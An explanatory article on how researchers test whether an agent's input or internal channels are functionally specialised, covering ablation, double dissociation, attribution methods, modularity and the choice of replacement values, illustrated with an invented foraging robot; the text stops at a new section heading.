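# Functional specialisation of input channels in trained agents, and how ablation tests it

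## What is an input channel, and what would it mean for one to be specialised?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it. Most agents receive their observations through several streams, or input channels, at once. A robot arm may have two cameras, sensors for the angles of its joints and a touch pad on its gripper. Nobody specifies what the agent should use each channel for. During training, it may come to rely on one channel for one ability and on another for a different ability. Researchers call this division of labour functional specialisation. The agent may also blend all the channels, or ignore some of them. Researchers usually test for specialisation by ablation, which means removing or altering one channel and measuring what the agent can no longer do.

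### A foraging robot and its channels

As an invented example, a small wheeled robot has to find food using a camera and a smell sensor whose reading rises as food gets nearer. Many times a second, a neural network turns the latest image and smell reading into speeds for the two wheels. This learned rule from observations to actions is the robot's policy. An episode is one run, from a starting position until the robot reaches the food or time runs out. The experimenter scores an episode by success, survival or return, which is the total reward the robot collected. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) over many episodes so that later ones score higher.

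A number called the training seed sets the random starting point for training. Different seeds give different robots, even with the same body and arena. Two such robots may forage equally well but divide the work between camera and nose differently. A result about one trained robot therefore initially applies only to that robot.

The camera and the smell sensor are input channels, which are separable streams of the agent's observations. The experimenter decides how finely to separate them, and could also treat the red, green and blue layers of the image as three channels. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied an agent that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They compressed each picture into six numbers, gave the agent two successive pictures at a time, and silenced each of the twelve inputs separately. Silencing either of two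 particular inputs greatly lowered the agent's score, while silencing most of the others made almost no difference.

An internal channel, by contrast, is a group of units inside the network, or a feature map (the responses of one learned filter across the whole image), which the network computes from its inputs. The experimenter knows before training what a camera measures, but training determines what an internal channel responds to, and that may well be a mix of sight and smell. Removing a robot's camera takes away the picture altogether, whereas removing one internal channel leaves a picture that the rest of the network can still process.

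"Ablation" also has two meanings, and machine-learning papers often use the word for both. In a post-training ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces a channel in the finished robot, keeps its weights fixed and tests it again. In a retrained ablation, the experimenter trains a new robot without the channel and compares it with the full one. The distinction matters because only the first method tests the existing agent, while the second shows what another agent could learn to do without. Post-training ablation is also closer to the word's origin, which *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) traces to the selective removal of brain tissue. The paper notes that ablation studies of neural networks at the time mostly changed a network's layers or structure.

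### Specialisation as a selective loss

A channel is functionally specialised if it supports one ability of the agent much more than others, so that removing it causes a selective loss. The channel's responses are only indirect evidence of what its removal would impair. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, observe that researchers often settle for a proxy called selectivity, meaning that a unit responds more strongly during one function than during another. A robot's smell sensor that responds only to food is perfectly selective, but removing it may not affect the robot's steering, because the robot may steer by sight alone.

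The size of a loss also doesn't determine whether it is selective. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then disabled its hidden units one by one. Disabling one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognise four different digits. Disabling another lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, but reduced accuracy on the digit 1 far more than on any other digit. The second unit is therefore more specialised, despite the smaller overall loss. An experimenter who recorded only overall accuracy could have ranked the two units by importance, but could not have identified which digits each one helped the network recognise.

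So a test of specialisation needs at least two measures of ability. Suppose the foraging robot has two tasks. In the search task, it has to reach food in an open arena without obstacles. In the crossing task, there is no food, and it has to get through a cluttered corridor without a collision. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for three robots trained from different seeds. With both channels working, each robot succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes on each task.

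| Robot | Channel removed | Search | Crossing | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Camera | 45 | 40 | General loss |
| A | Smell | 50 | 45 | General loss |
| B | Camera | 84 | 35 | Single dissociation |
| B | Smell | 88 | 60 | Single dissociation |
| C | Camera | 86 | 30 | Double dissociation |
| C | Smell | 25 | 88 | Double dissociation |

Robot A does badly at both tasks, whichever channel it loses. Its policy may combine sight and smell for both tasks, or the network may never have encountered a blank camera or a smell sensor with no signal, so that either one disrupts its steering. The scores fit both explanations and give no sign of specialisation.

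Without its camera, Robot B searches nearly as well as before but crosses the corridor very poorly. This is a single dissociation, in which one removal harms one task and spares another. It doesn't show that the camera is for avoiding obstacles, because crossing may just be the harder task. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare walking with running. Plenty of people can walk normally but hardly run, because running puts more strain on the same legs and lungs. Losing smell also harms Robot B's crossing and spares its search, although the smell of food has nothing to do with obstacles. This suggests that any disturbance harms crossing first.

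A single dissociation can also come from how the experimenter measures the tasks. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which covers experiments that disturb brain areas with magnetic pulses, lists a difference in sensitivity between the two tasks as a possible confound. If the search task has a generous time limit, a robot that takes twice as long to find food after the ablation will still count as successful, and the experimenter will miss a real loss.

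Robot C shows a double dissociation. Removing the camera harms crossing and spares search, and removing smell does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because crossing would have to be harder than search in one row and easier in the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* credits a short formal version of this argument to Schmidt and Biafora. Let *p* be the working capacity the robot has left after a removal, and suppose that both scores depend on *p* alone, with search equal to *f*(*p*), crossing equal to *g*(*p*), and neither function falling as *p* rises. Robot C searches worse without smell than without the camera, so *p* must be lower without smell. It crosses worse without the camera than without smell, so *p* must be lower without the camera. These conclusions contradict each other, so no single capacity can produce the pattern through any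 such functions.

This argument requires comparing scores down the columns of the table, one task at a time. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, takes this point from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. A robot might score 85 on search and 60 on crossing without its camera, and 10 on search and 30 on crossing without smell. Comparing along the rows suggests a double dissociation, because the robot does better on search without its camera and better on crossing without smell. But losing smell harms both tasks more than losing the camera does. Damage to a single capacity could explain all four scores if search withstands mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while crossing declines steadily. Robot C passes the stricter test because removing one channel does more harm to search and removing the other does more harm to crossing.

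### Where the logic comes from

This way of reasoning is much older than neural networks. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that the animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and movement and judgment without the cerebrum. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes was known to impair visual discrimination. Teuber saw that finding touch intact in the same patients would not settle what the temporal lobes were for, because visual discrimination might just be more vulnerable than touch. Better evidence would be damage elsewhere that impaired touch and spared vision.

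Davies describes two patients whose cases show how such evidence can support or undermine a theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat a string of six digits. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On this account, HM had lost the later stage and kept the earlier one. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he learned new material normally. The theory could not explain his case, and opinion moved towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

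Davies still insists that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself. It supports whichever theory explains it best, and there may be several candidates. Chater and Ganis built a counterexample from a small memory circuit of seven logic gates. The circuit can either repeat each incoming symbol or hold on to one symbol and ignore the rest. They damaged it in every way they could. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. The circuit does not have a separate module for each task, although that is the obvious inference from these results. To the extent that it divides into larger parts, each part works in both tasks.

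Ablating an input channel leaves less to infer than ablating a brain region, because an experimenter who unplugs a camera knows exactly which stream has gone. Robot C's scores support the claim that it depends on sight for crossing and on smell for search. They do not show that its network contains separate modules for crossing and search, which is a claim about internal channels and needs its own evidence. Like most classical lesion studies, the tests in the table also remove one element at a time, a procedure that gave Fakhar and Hilgetag biased results in their Space Invaders agent.

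### Carrying, using and needing information

Much confusion about specialisation comes from treating three claims as the same: that a channel carries some information, that the agent uses it, and that the agent needs it.

The smell channel carries information about the food's distance if someone can work out the distance from the sensor's readings, whether or not the robot's policy uses them. For internal channels, the standard tool is a probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may never use this information, which may be left over from earlier processing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in the language model BERT by removing properties such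 as part of speech from its internal representations and measuring how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

The agent uses the information if changing it changes what the agent does. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene, for instance by feeding the robot a false smell reading and watching the wheels. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a preprint on image networks that count objects, shows that probing can both overstate and understate how much a network uses information. In the final layer, probes could read the count very accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but swapping in activity from elsewhere no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the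 count.

Saying that an agent needs a channel is a stronger claim than saying that it uses one. A robot that steers towards food by sight and smell uses both channels but may need neither, because each can substitute for the other. Researchers call this redundancy. Because of it, if removing a channel has no visible effect, that is only weak evidence that the agent ignored the channel. Lesions give more direct evidence of need than most methods do. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) write in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that lesions have an advantage over brain imaging because they can identify the regions that are necessary for a function, while imaging shows the regions that are involved in it.

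Whether an agent needs an input channel depends on the conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about features inside a network. If a behaviour disappears when a feature is removed, the feature was necessary in the conditions of the test, but another feature might compensate under other conditions. Similarly, the foraging robot may need smell in the dark but not in daylight. The need for a channel also depends on whether the agent has a chance to adapt. Rinaldo et al. (2024), in *Left/Right Brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*, built a movement controller with two connected halves, one better at reaching for a target and the other at holding a position. When they cut the connection and allowed one more round of training, the controller regained nearly all of its skill at reaching. They concluded that the half that specialised in reaching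 was sufficient for that task, without signals from the other half.

These distinctions matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, because an explanation of what an agent relies on should predict how the agent fails. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to state what operation a component performs and to derive from it what a disturbance should and shouldn't change. For robot C, the account would be that it avoids obstacles by sight and finds food by smell. Then fog in the corridor should cause collisions, fog in the open arena should have little effect, and a blocked nose should leave the robot wandering without hitting anything. If the robot stops finding food in the fog, the account is wrong, even if activity in the network closely tracked the smell of food.

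## What first suggests that a channel has a particular role?

Researchers use ablation to test a role they already suspect a channel has. They can easily try every combination in a robot with two channels and two tasks, but an agent with a dozen sensors, or a network with hundreds of internal channels, has too many, so they first look for candidates. They may look at what activates a channel, as they have done in agents that solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles, or feed an evolved agent controlled signals and record its responses. Two more general approaches are to estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and to search the network's connections for groups of neurons that work together.

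### Dividing an output among the inputs

Attribution methods divide one output of a network among its inputs. When the inputs are pixels, researchers often display the result as a saliency map, an image in which the influential pixels light up. A simple version multiplies each input by its gradient:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is one input, *y* is the output, and the gradient ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which *y* changes when *x*ᵢ alone changes slightly. A channel's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its inputs.

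Suppose the foraging robot's camera outputs *c*, its smell sensor outputs *s*, and its forward speed is *y* = 2*c* + 0.5*s*. With *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, the speed is 1.0. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the camera's attribution is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the smell sensor's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The gradients alone would make the camera look four times as important as smell. In this simple case, each attribution also equals the speed the robot would lose if that reading dropped to zero.

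The match fails when the network is not linear. If the effect of smell levels off, so that *y* = 2*c* + min(*s*, 0.4), the same readings still give a speed of 1.0, but a small change in *s* no longer alters it. The gradient for *s* is then zero and so is the attribution, although a smell reading of zero would cut the speed to 0.6. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path from zero to the actual reading. As *s* rises from 0 to 0.8, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the reading of 0.8 gives 0.4, the full contribution of smell.

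Perturbation methods blur or mask a small part of the input and measure how much the output changes, without using gradients. This is a small ablation, but it is applied to a single recorded moment, so the altered action never affects what the robot senses next and errors can't build up.

### Reading and editing a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received one small image at a time and had no memory. Its network chose actions and also estimated the chance of finishing the level. The researchers used integrated gradients to calculate which parts of a hidden layer raised or lowered this estimate, and compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few features. They labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws,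 another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

These labels helped explain some of the network's errors. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step, and the attribution pointed to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had apparently classified as a coin. At another point, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

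To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature. In a second copy of the agent, they did the same with the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
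|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

This is a double dissociation between two internal channels, as predicted from the attribution. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, though enemies in this game can change direction.

However, this interpretation was incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, the agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, far more than after the edit. Even with repeated edits, the researchers could not get the agent past about half of full blindness to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities.

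Attribution also becomes ambiguous when inputs tend to occur together. In CoinRun, both the coin and a long wall appear at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by two percentage points there, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The estimates would be much the same, but in the second case the wall would have a negative attribution. The researchers suggested this might explain why some features had attributions with an unexpected sign.

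Two researchers judged whether features made sense in agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of features after training on 100 levels and 84 per cent after training on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at, but the gap suggests that an agent trained in a narrow environment may have few features that a person can label.

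### Attention profiles across the senses

A claim about a channel's role covers many moments, but a saliency map describes only one. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) condensed many maps into a single "attention profile" and recalculated it throughout training. "Attention" here means a share of saliency and is unrelated to the attention layers in language models.

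Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and shares its value out among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, and the total stays the same at every step. The profile for an object or channel *o* is

*h*(*o*) = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ Σₖ *R*ₖ(*x*) × *R*ₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*)

*X* is a fixed set of 50 observations, and *k* runs over the neurons in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90 per cent of the relevance. *R*ₖ(*x*) is the relevance of neuron *k* to the output, and *R*ₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*) is the share of that neuron's relevance that falls on *o*. Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 0.7, with a fraction 0.2 of it falling on vision, and another has a relevance of 0.3, with a fraction 0.8 of it falling on vision. Vision then scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 for that observation.

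Beylier and colleagues applied this to a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which received vision and proprioception (the body's sense of its own joints and forces). In one task, the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose early in training, while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, then shifted to vision as the reward came to depend on the car's position. In the other task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen, and the agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. The paper reports three agents per task in its text but ten in a figure caption, so it is unclear how firmly these trends are established.

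The button result suggested that the agents had overfitted to a redundant sense. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could read the colour from the screen and find the right button by joint position, without looking at the buttons. To test this, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents on a version in which the buttons shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. The agents with moving buttons paid significantly more attention to them (*p* = 0.009, meaning a gap this large would be rare if the two groups were alike).

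This supports the idea that attention to a channel depends on how useful it is, but it leaves the claim about the original agents open. The agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others, so some of the difference in attention may reflect the difference in skill. When the team repeated the analysis with plain gradients, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically conclusive. They also did not remove any channel in this task. A direct test would be to hide the buttons from an agent trained on fixed ones and see whether it still pressed the right one.

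They came closer to such a test in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up placing about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks removed nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' score at some stages of training but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Changing the wall and the score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Scores on the normal game would not have revealed this weakness, because QR-DQN agents did about as well there as A2C and PPO agents.

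The choice of saliency method can also affect which parts of the input appear important. Beylier and colleagues tried four methods on a version of Pong. Relevance propagation assigned most of the relevance to the balls, paddles and scores, while the other three methods assigned more than 60 per cent to the background. All four gave the same result for which ball an agent favoured, so comparisons between objects may be more reliable than absolute shares. Beylier and colleagues also cite a finding by Atrey and colleagues (2019) that researchers had verified only 7 per cent of such interpretations by experiment.

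### Finding modules in the connections

The network's wiring can also suggest a channel's role. If one group of neurons connects the horizontal position of a goal to the actions "left" and "right", and hardly connects to anything else, it probably handles horizontal movement. Ordinary training rarely produces groups this separate, so in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) changed the training to encourage them.

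Their agents moved through small grids towards a goal or a particular key, in some cases avoiding moving obstacles. The inputs were the coordinates of objects relative to the agent. The team gave every neuron a position on a plane and charged the network a cost for each connection:

cost = λ Σ log((*d*ᵢⱼ − 0.95) |*w*ᵢⱼ| + 1)

The distance between neurons *i* and *j* is *d*ᵢⱼ, the weight of their connection is *w*ᵢⱼ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbouring layers lie one unit apart. A connection of weight 1 that runs straight from one layer to the next adds about 0.05λ to the penalty, while one that also crosses half the width of the network adds about 0.16λ. Because of the logarithm, two weak connections add more than one connection of twice the weight, which pushes the network towards fewer links. During training, the algorithm also swapped neurons within a layer whenever that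 lowered the total penalty.

To find groups automatically, the team started from the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for detecting communities in networks. It searches for a grouping in which the links inside groups are stronger than chance would produce, by maximising

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*) δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

*A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two neurons, *k*ᵢ is the total strength of neuron *i*'s links, and *m* is the total for the network. The last term is 1 if both neurons belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. In a layered network, this tends to cut a module into pieces, partly because each input fans out to many neurons. The extended version leaves out the inputs at first and later assigns each one to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this improves a combined score. The score is higher when groups connect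 mostly within themselves and match a second grouping based on which neurons are active together. The merging step alone raised the isolation of the groups by 16.8 per cent and their agreement with the activity-based grouping by 33.7 per cent.

Soligo and colleagues then checked what the modules did by replacing all the parameters in a module with −50, which was meant to disable it. In one network that had to reach a key, disabling the first module reduced up and down moves from 51 to 2.4 per cent of all moves, and disabling the second reduced left and right moves from 49 to 3 per cent. In a network for the three-dimensional grid, disabling one of three modules reduced forward and backward moves from 36 to 6 per cent. The separation was weaker in a key-finding network that had trained with a lighter penalty, where disabling one module nearly eliminated up and down moves, but disabling the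 other reduced left and right moves by less than half.

These figures show clearly that each module drives movement along one axis. They are weaker evidence about whether the other abilities remain intact. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so when vertical moves disappear, the horizontal share must rise, whether or not those moves are sensible. Soligo and colleagues point out that the proportion of moves ending in failure did not increase in the grids with obstacles, but the disabled agents also made many more moves that ended in neither success nor failure, which by itself lowers that proportion. In the three-dimensional network, disabling the forward-backward module cut the failure rate of left and right moves from 8.3 to 2.5 per cent, but it also cut their success rate from 21.7 to 1.2 per cent.

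In the three-dimensional network, disabling a module lowered the success rate from 0.77 to between 0.40 and 0.53, while reversing the sign of every parameter in a module lowered it to between 0.09 and 0.39. This is what one would expect if the module chose the direction of movement along an axis, because an agent that moves the wrong way does worse than one that hardly moves along that axis. However, the detailed results come from one example network per setting, and the penalty helped to create the modules that the algorithm found. When modules first appeared, success rates in the two obstacle grids had already dropped by about 12 per cent, though the loss in the key task was only 0.8 per cent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary agents divide their work in this way.

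The same approach also suggested an unexpected role for an input channel. In Pong, the sparse network kept strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent in this game follows the ball, so its position is a good substitute for the ball's. The connections showed that the agent relied on this substitute, which would fail against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues trained new agents without that input and found that they could still win every game, so the task did not require it.

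### From "active" or "salient" to "needed"

A channel can have high saliency even when the agent hardly needs it and the attribution is mathematically correct. Suppose the foraging robot's speed *y* is the larger of its camera reading *c* and its smell reading *s*, so *y* = max(*c*, *s*), with *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8. A small change in smell has no effect on the speed, so the camera receives the whole attribution of 0.9 and smell receives none. Integrated gradients give the same result. But if the camera fails, the speed drops only to 0.8, because the smell reading then sets it.

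A channel's responses can mislead in a similar way. The best-known test of this is by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who studied image classifiers. They measured how selectively each unit responded to one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity by comparing its average activity for the class that activates it most with its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the damage to the network's performance. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two rankings. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428,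 so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units could give a misleading picture of a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and 15 per cent on bedrooms. The classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched what the removed unit responded to. Removing a more selective unit caused a larger loss on its worst-affected class but a smaller loss overall.

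The two results are compatible, and the second fits the definition of specialisation as a selective loss, but it does not make selectivity a dependable guide. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation between selectivity and the worst loss on any class with a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, and many were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that other researchers found that removing a selective unit sometimes harmed a different class from the one it responded to. The paper suggests that findings in this area may conflict because researchers usually remove one unit at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives an example in which selectivity appeared mildly helpful once researchers removed several units together, and attributes the discrepancy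 to redundancy.

Newer preprints show how large the effect of redundancy can be. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing that unit's output barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the distinction from every unit in the layer at once did 148 times as much damage as removing a random pattern of the same size. The unit's activity correctly indicated a distinction the network was using, although the network did not need that particular unit. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), some units became active one after another during a delay, much like "time cells" in the brain. Removing any single unit had little effect, and the two units whose removal did the most harm were not part of the sequence.

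Selectivity can be a better guide to a unit's role when it describes the unit's effects instead of its responses. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), the researchers switched off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006 per cent of the total. Performance showed almost no change when they chose the neurons at random or by average impact on the network. It fell by 17.8 per cent when they chose neurons whose impact was much greater on text from the target task than on random text.

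The size of a unit's weights can also predict how much damage removing it will do. Zhou and colleagues found that weight size tracked both overall losses and losses on single classes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports removing the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest weights from two image classifiers. Accuracy on ten classes fell to about 10 per cent, which is chance, and 20 further rounds of training did not restore it. Retraining did repair the damage when the removed neurons came from any other weight range. Large weights can therefore help an experimenter find units that are hard to replace, but they do not show which ability those units support.

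## What exactly is removed when a channel is ablated?

A trained network has a fixed set of inputs and computes an action from whatever numbers they contain. To test a channel's suspected role by removing it, the experimenter usually has to replace its values with others, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

### Seven replacements for one distance sensor

Suppose the foraging robot also has a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, from 0 to 4 metres. The robot steers by its camera. Its speed in metres per second is a quarter of the distance reading, and it backs away if the reading falls below 0.2. It spends half its time among clutter, with readings near 0.5, and half in the open, with readings near 3.5. The mean reading μ is therefore 2.0, and the standard deviation σ is 1.5.

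At time *t*, a box stands 1.2 metres ahead, so the true reading *x*ₜ is 1.2 and the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second. The table shows what the robot does if the experimenter replaces *x*ₜ with *r*ₜ.

| Replacement | Formula | Reading supplied | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *r*ₜ = 0 | 0 | Backs away |
| Mean | *r*ₜ = μ | 2.0 | Drives at 0.5 m/s |
| Noise | *r*ₜ = μ + σεₜ | −0.7 | Backs away |
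| Resampling | *r*ₜ = *x*′ₜ | 3.6 | Drives at 0.9 m/s |
| Freezing | *r*ₜ = *x*ₛ | 2.8 | Drives at 0.7 m/s |
| "Missing" mask | (*r*ₜ, *m*ₜ) = (*c*, 0) | 0, marked as missing | Depends on its training |
| Activation patching | *r*ₜ = *x*ₜ(B) | 3.8 | Drives at 0.95 m/s |

On this sensor, zero means that an obstacle is touching the robot. Setting the channel to zero therefore gives the robot a false contact reading at every step instead of withholding information, and the robot keeps backing away from an obstacle that isn't there. Zero has a meaning on many other channels too. On a joint sensor it indicates a particular posture, and on a camera it is usually a black image.

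Replacing the reading with its mean removes the variation but keeps the average level, so the robot drives at a moderate speed wherever it is. This is a reasonable way to test whether the robot needs up-to-date distances. But the mean, 2.0, is an unusual reading for this robot, because its real readings cluster around 0.5 and 3.5.

The noise formula adds a fresh random number εₜ, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and scaled by σ. In the table, εₜ is −1.8, which produces a negative distance, a value the sensor could never report. Some researchers add noise to the true value instead of replacing it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a way to test explanations of neural networks, warns that added noise can take a network outside its normal range, or have no effect if the original values are much larger than the noise. For example, if the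 distance sensor reported millimetres, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hardly change a reading of 1,200.

In resampling, *x*′ₜ is the reading from the same time step of another, randomly chosen episode. The readings and their order are realistic, but they no longer match the robot's surroundings. For example, the camera may show a box getting closer while the distance reading rises. Each channel looks normal by itself, but the combination may never have occurred in training.

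Freezing a channel repeats *x*ₛ, the last reading before the ablation began. This removes only information about what has changed since then, so a short test may show little effect because the old reading is still nearly right. Freezing also imitates a real fault, such as a camera that stalls on its last frame.

With a "missing" mask, the network receives a fixed placeholder *c* and a separate flag *m*ₜ, which is 1 for a real reading and 0 for a missing one. This comes closest to removing the information without supplying false information, but only if the network learned during training what the flag means; otherwise the flag is another unfamiliar input.

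Activation patching takes the replacement value from a contrasting input, B, that matches the original in all but one respect, which here is the same corridor without the box. Patching therefore gives the robot false information about one thing rather than removing information. If the robot speeds up, this shows that the sensor's information about the box controls its speed.

The same replacements work on internal channels. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) say the component whose importance researchers might measure can be anything from a single neuron to an entire layer. Setting a unit to zero requires the same care here, because 0 is not a neutral state for a unit whose activity normally stays around 5.

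### Missing information or a strange input?

Robot A's general loss may have come from the blank camera image being unlike the inputs in its training, rather than from the missing visual information. Researchers call such an input off-distribution.

Another invented robot controls both steering and speed by camera. It uses its distance sensor only to back away after touching something, which rarely happens. With both channels working, it crosses the corridor in 90 per cent of episodes. If the experimenter replaces the distance reading with its mean, the success rate stays close to 90 per cent. If the experimenter replaces it with zero, which the robot treats as contact, the robot backs away from the start and never crosses. The second result would suggest that the sensor is essential, although the robot hardly needs it.

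Using the mean can also mislead. Because the robot now never backs away, the experimenter will miss the sensor's role in recovering from contact unless some episodes include a collision. A more complicated policy might also treat a constant reading as a sign that the robot is stuck.

### The dispute over mean ablation

Researchers who study internal channels often use mean ablation, but they disagree about how much to trust it. The causal scrubbing method tests an explanation of a network by replacing everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, then checking whether the network performs as before. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recommends resampling for these replacements, on the grounds that zero and mean ablation take the network off-distribution "in an unprincipled manner".

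Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used mean ablation despite the criticism, which they answered, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then set the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected internal parts, that could do the task while everything outside it was held at its average activity. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

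They answered three objections to mean ablation. The first is that average values can be off-distribution. They replied that this matters only if the circuit depends on the parts they had called irrelevant, and that if it does, implausible values should hurt performance much more often than help it. The second is that mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably. They accepted that it might make the results noisier, but thought it unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was. The third is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. To reduce this risk, they also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed.

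The first two replies are convincing only when a test is meant to show that the ablated parts do not matter. Gao and colleagues made that claim about the parts outside the circuit, so any harm from strange values would have counted against them. When an experimenter ablates a robot's sensor to show that the robot needs it, such harm supports the claim. The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' reverse test, where they hoped for a collapse. It is also not certain that strange values rarely help. Their algorithm chose which parts to ablate partly by how well the network then performed, so it could have favoured combinations whose average values happened to be useful.

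Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation because a truly irrelevant part should tolerate being set to any value it took during training, not just its mean. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to achieve.

In the forum discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, a participant argues that resampling pushes a network towards one particular wrong output. For instance, a distance of 3.6 metres taken from another episode indicates to the foraging robot that the path is clear. Averaging over many other episodes makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but each still supplies a false distance. The discussion also suggests that the right replacement depends on the question, and that zero ablation is suited to finding out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch.

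### What "touch removed" means in four robot models

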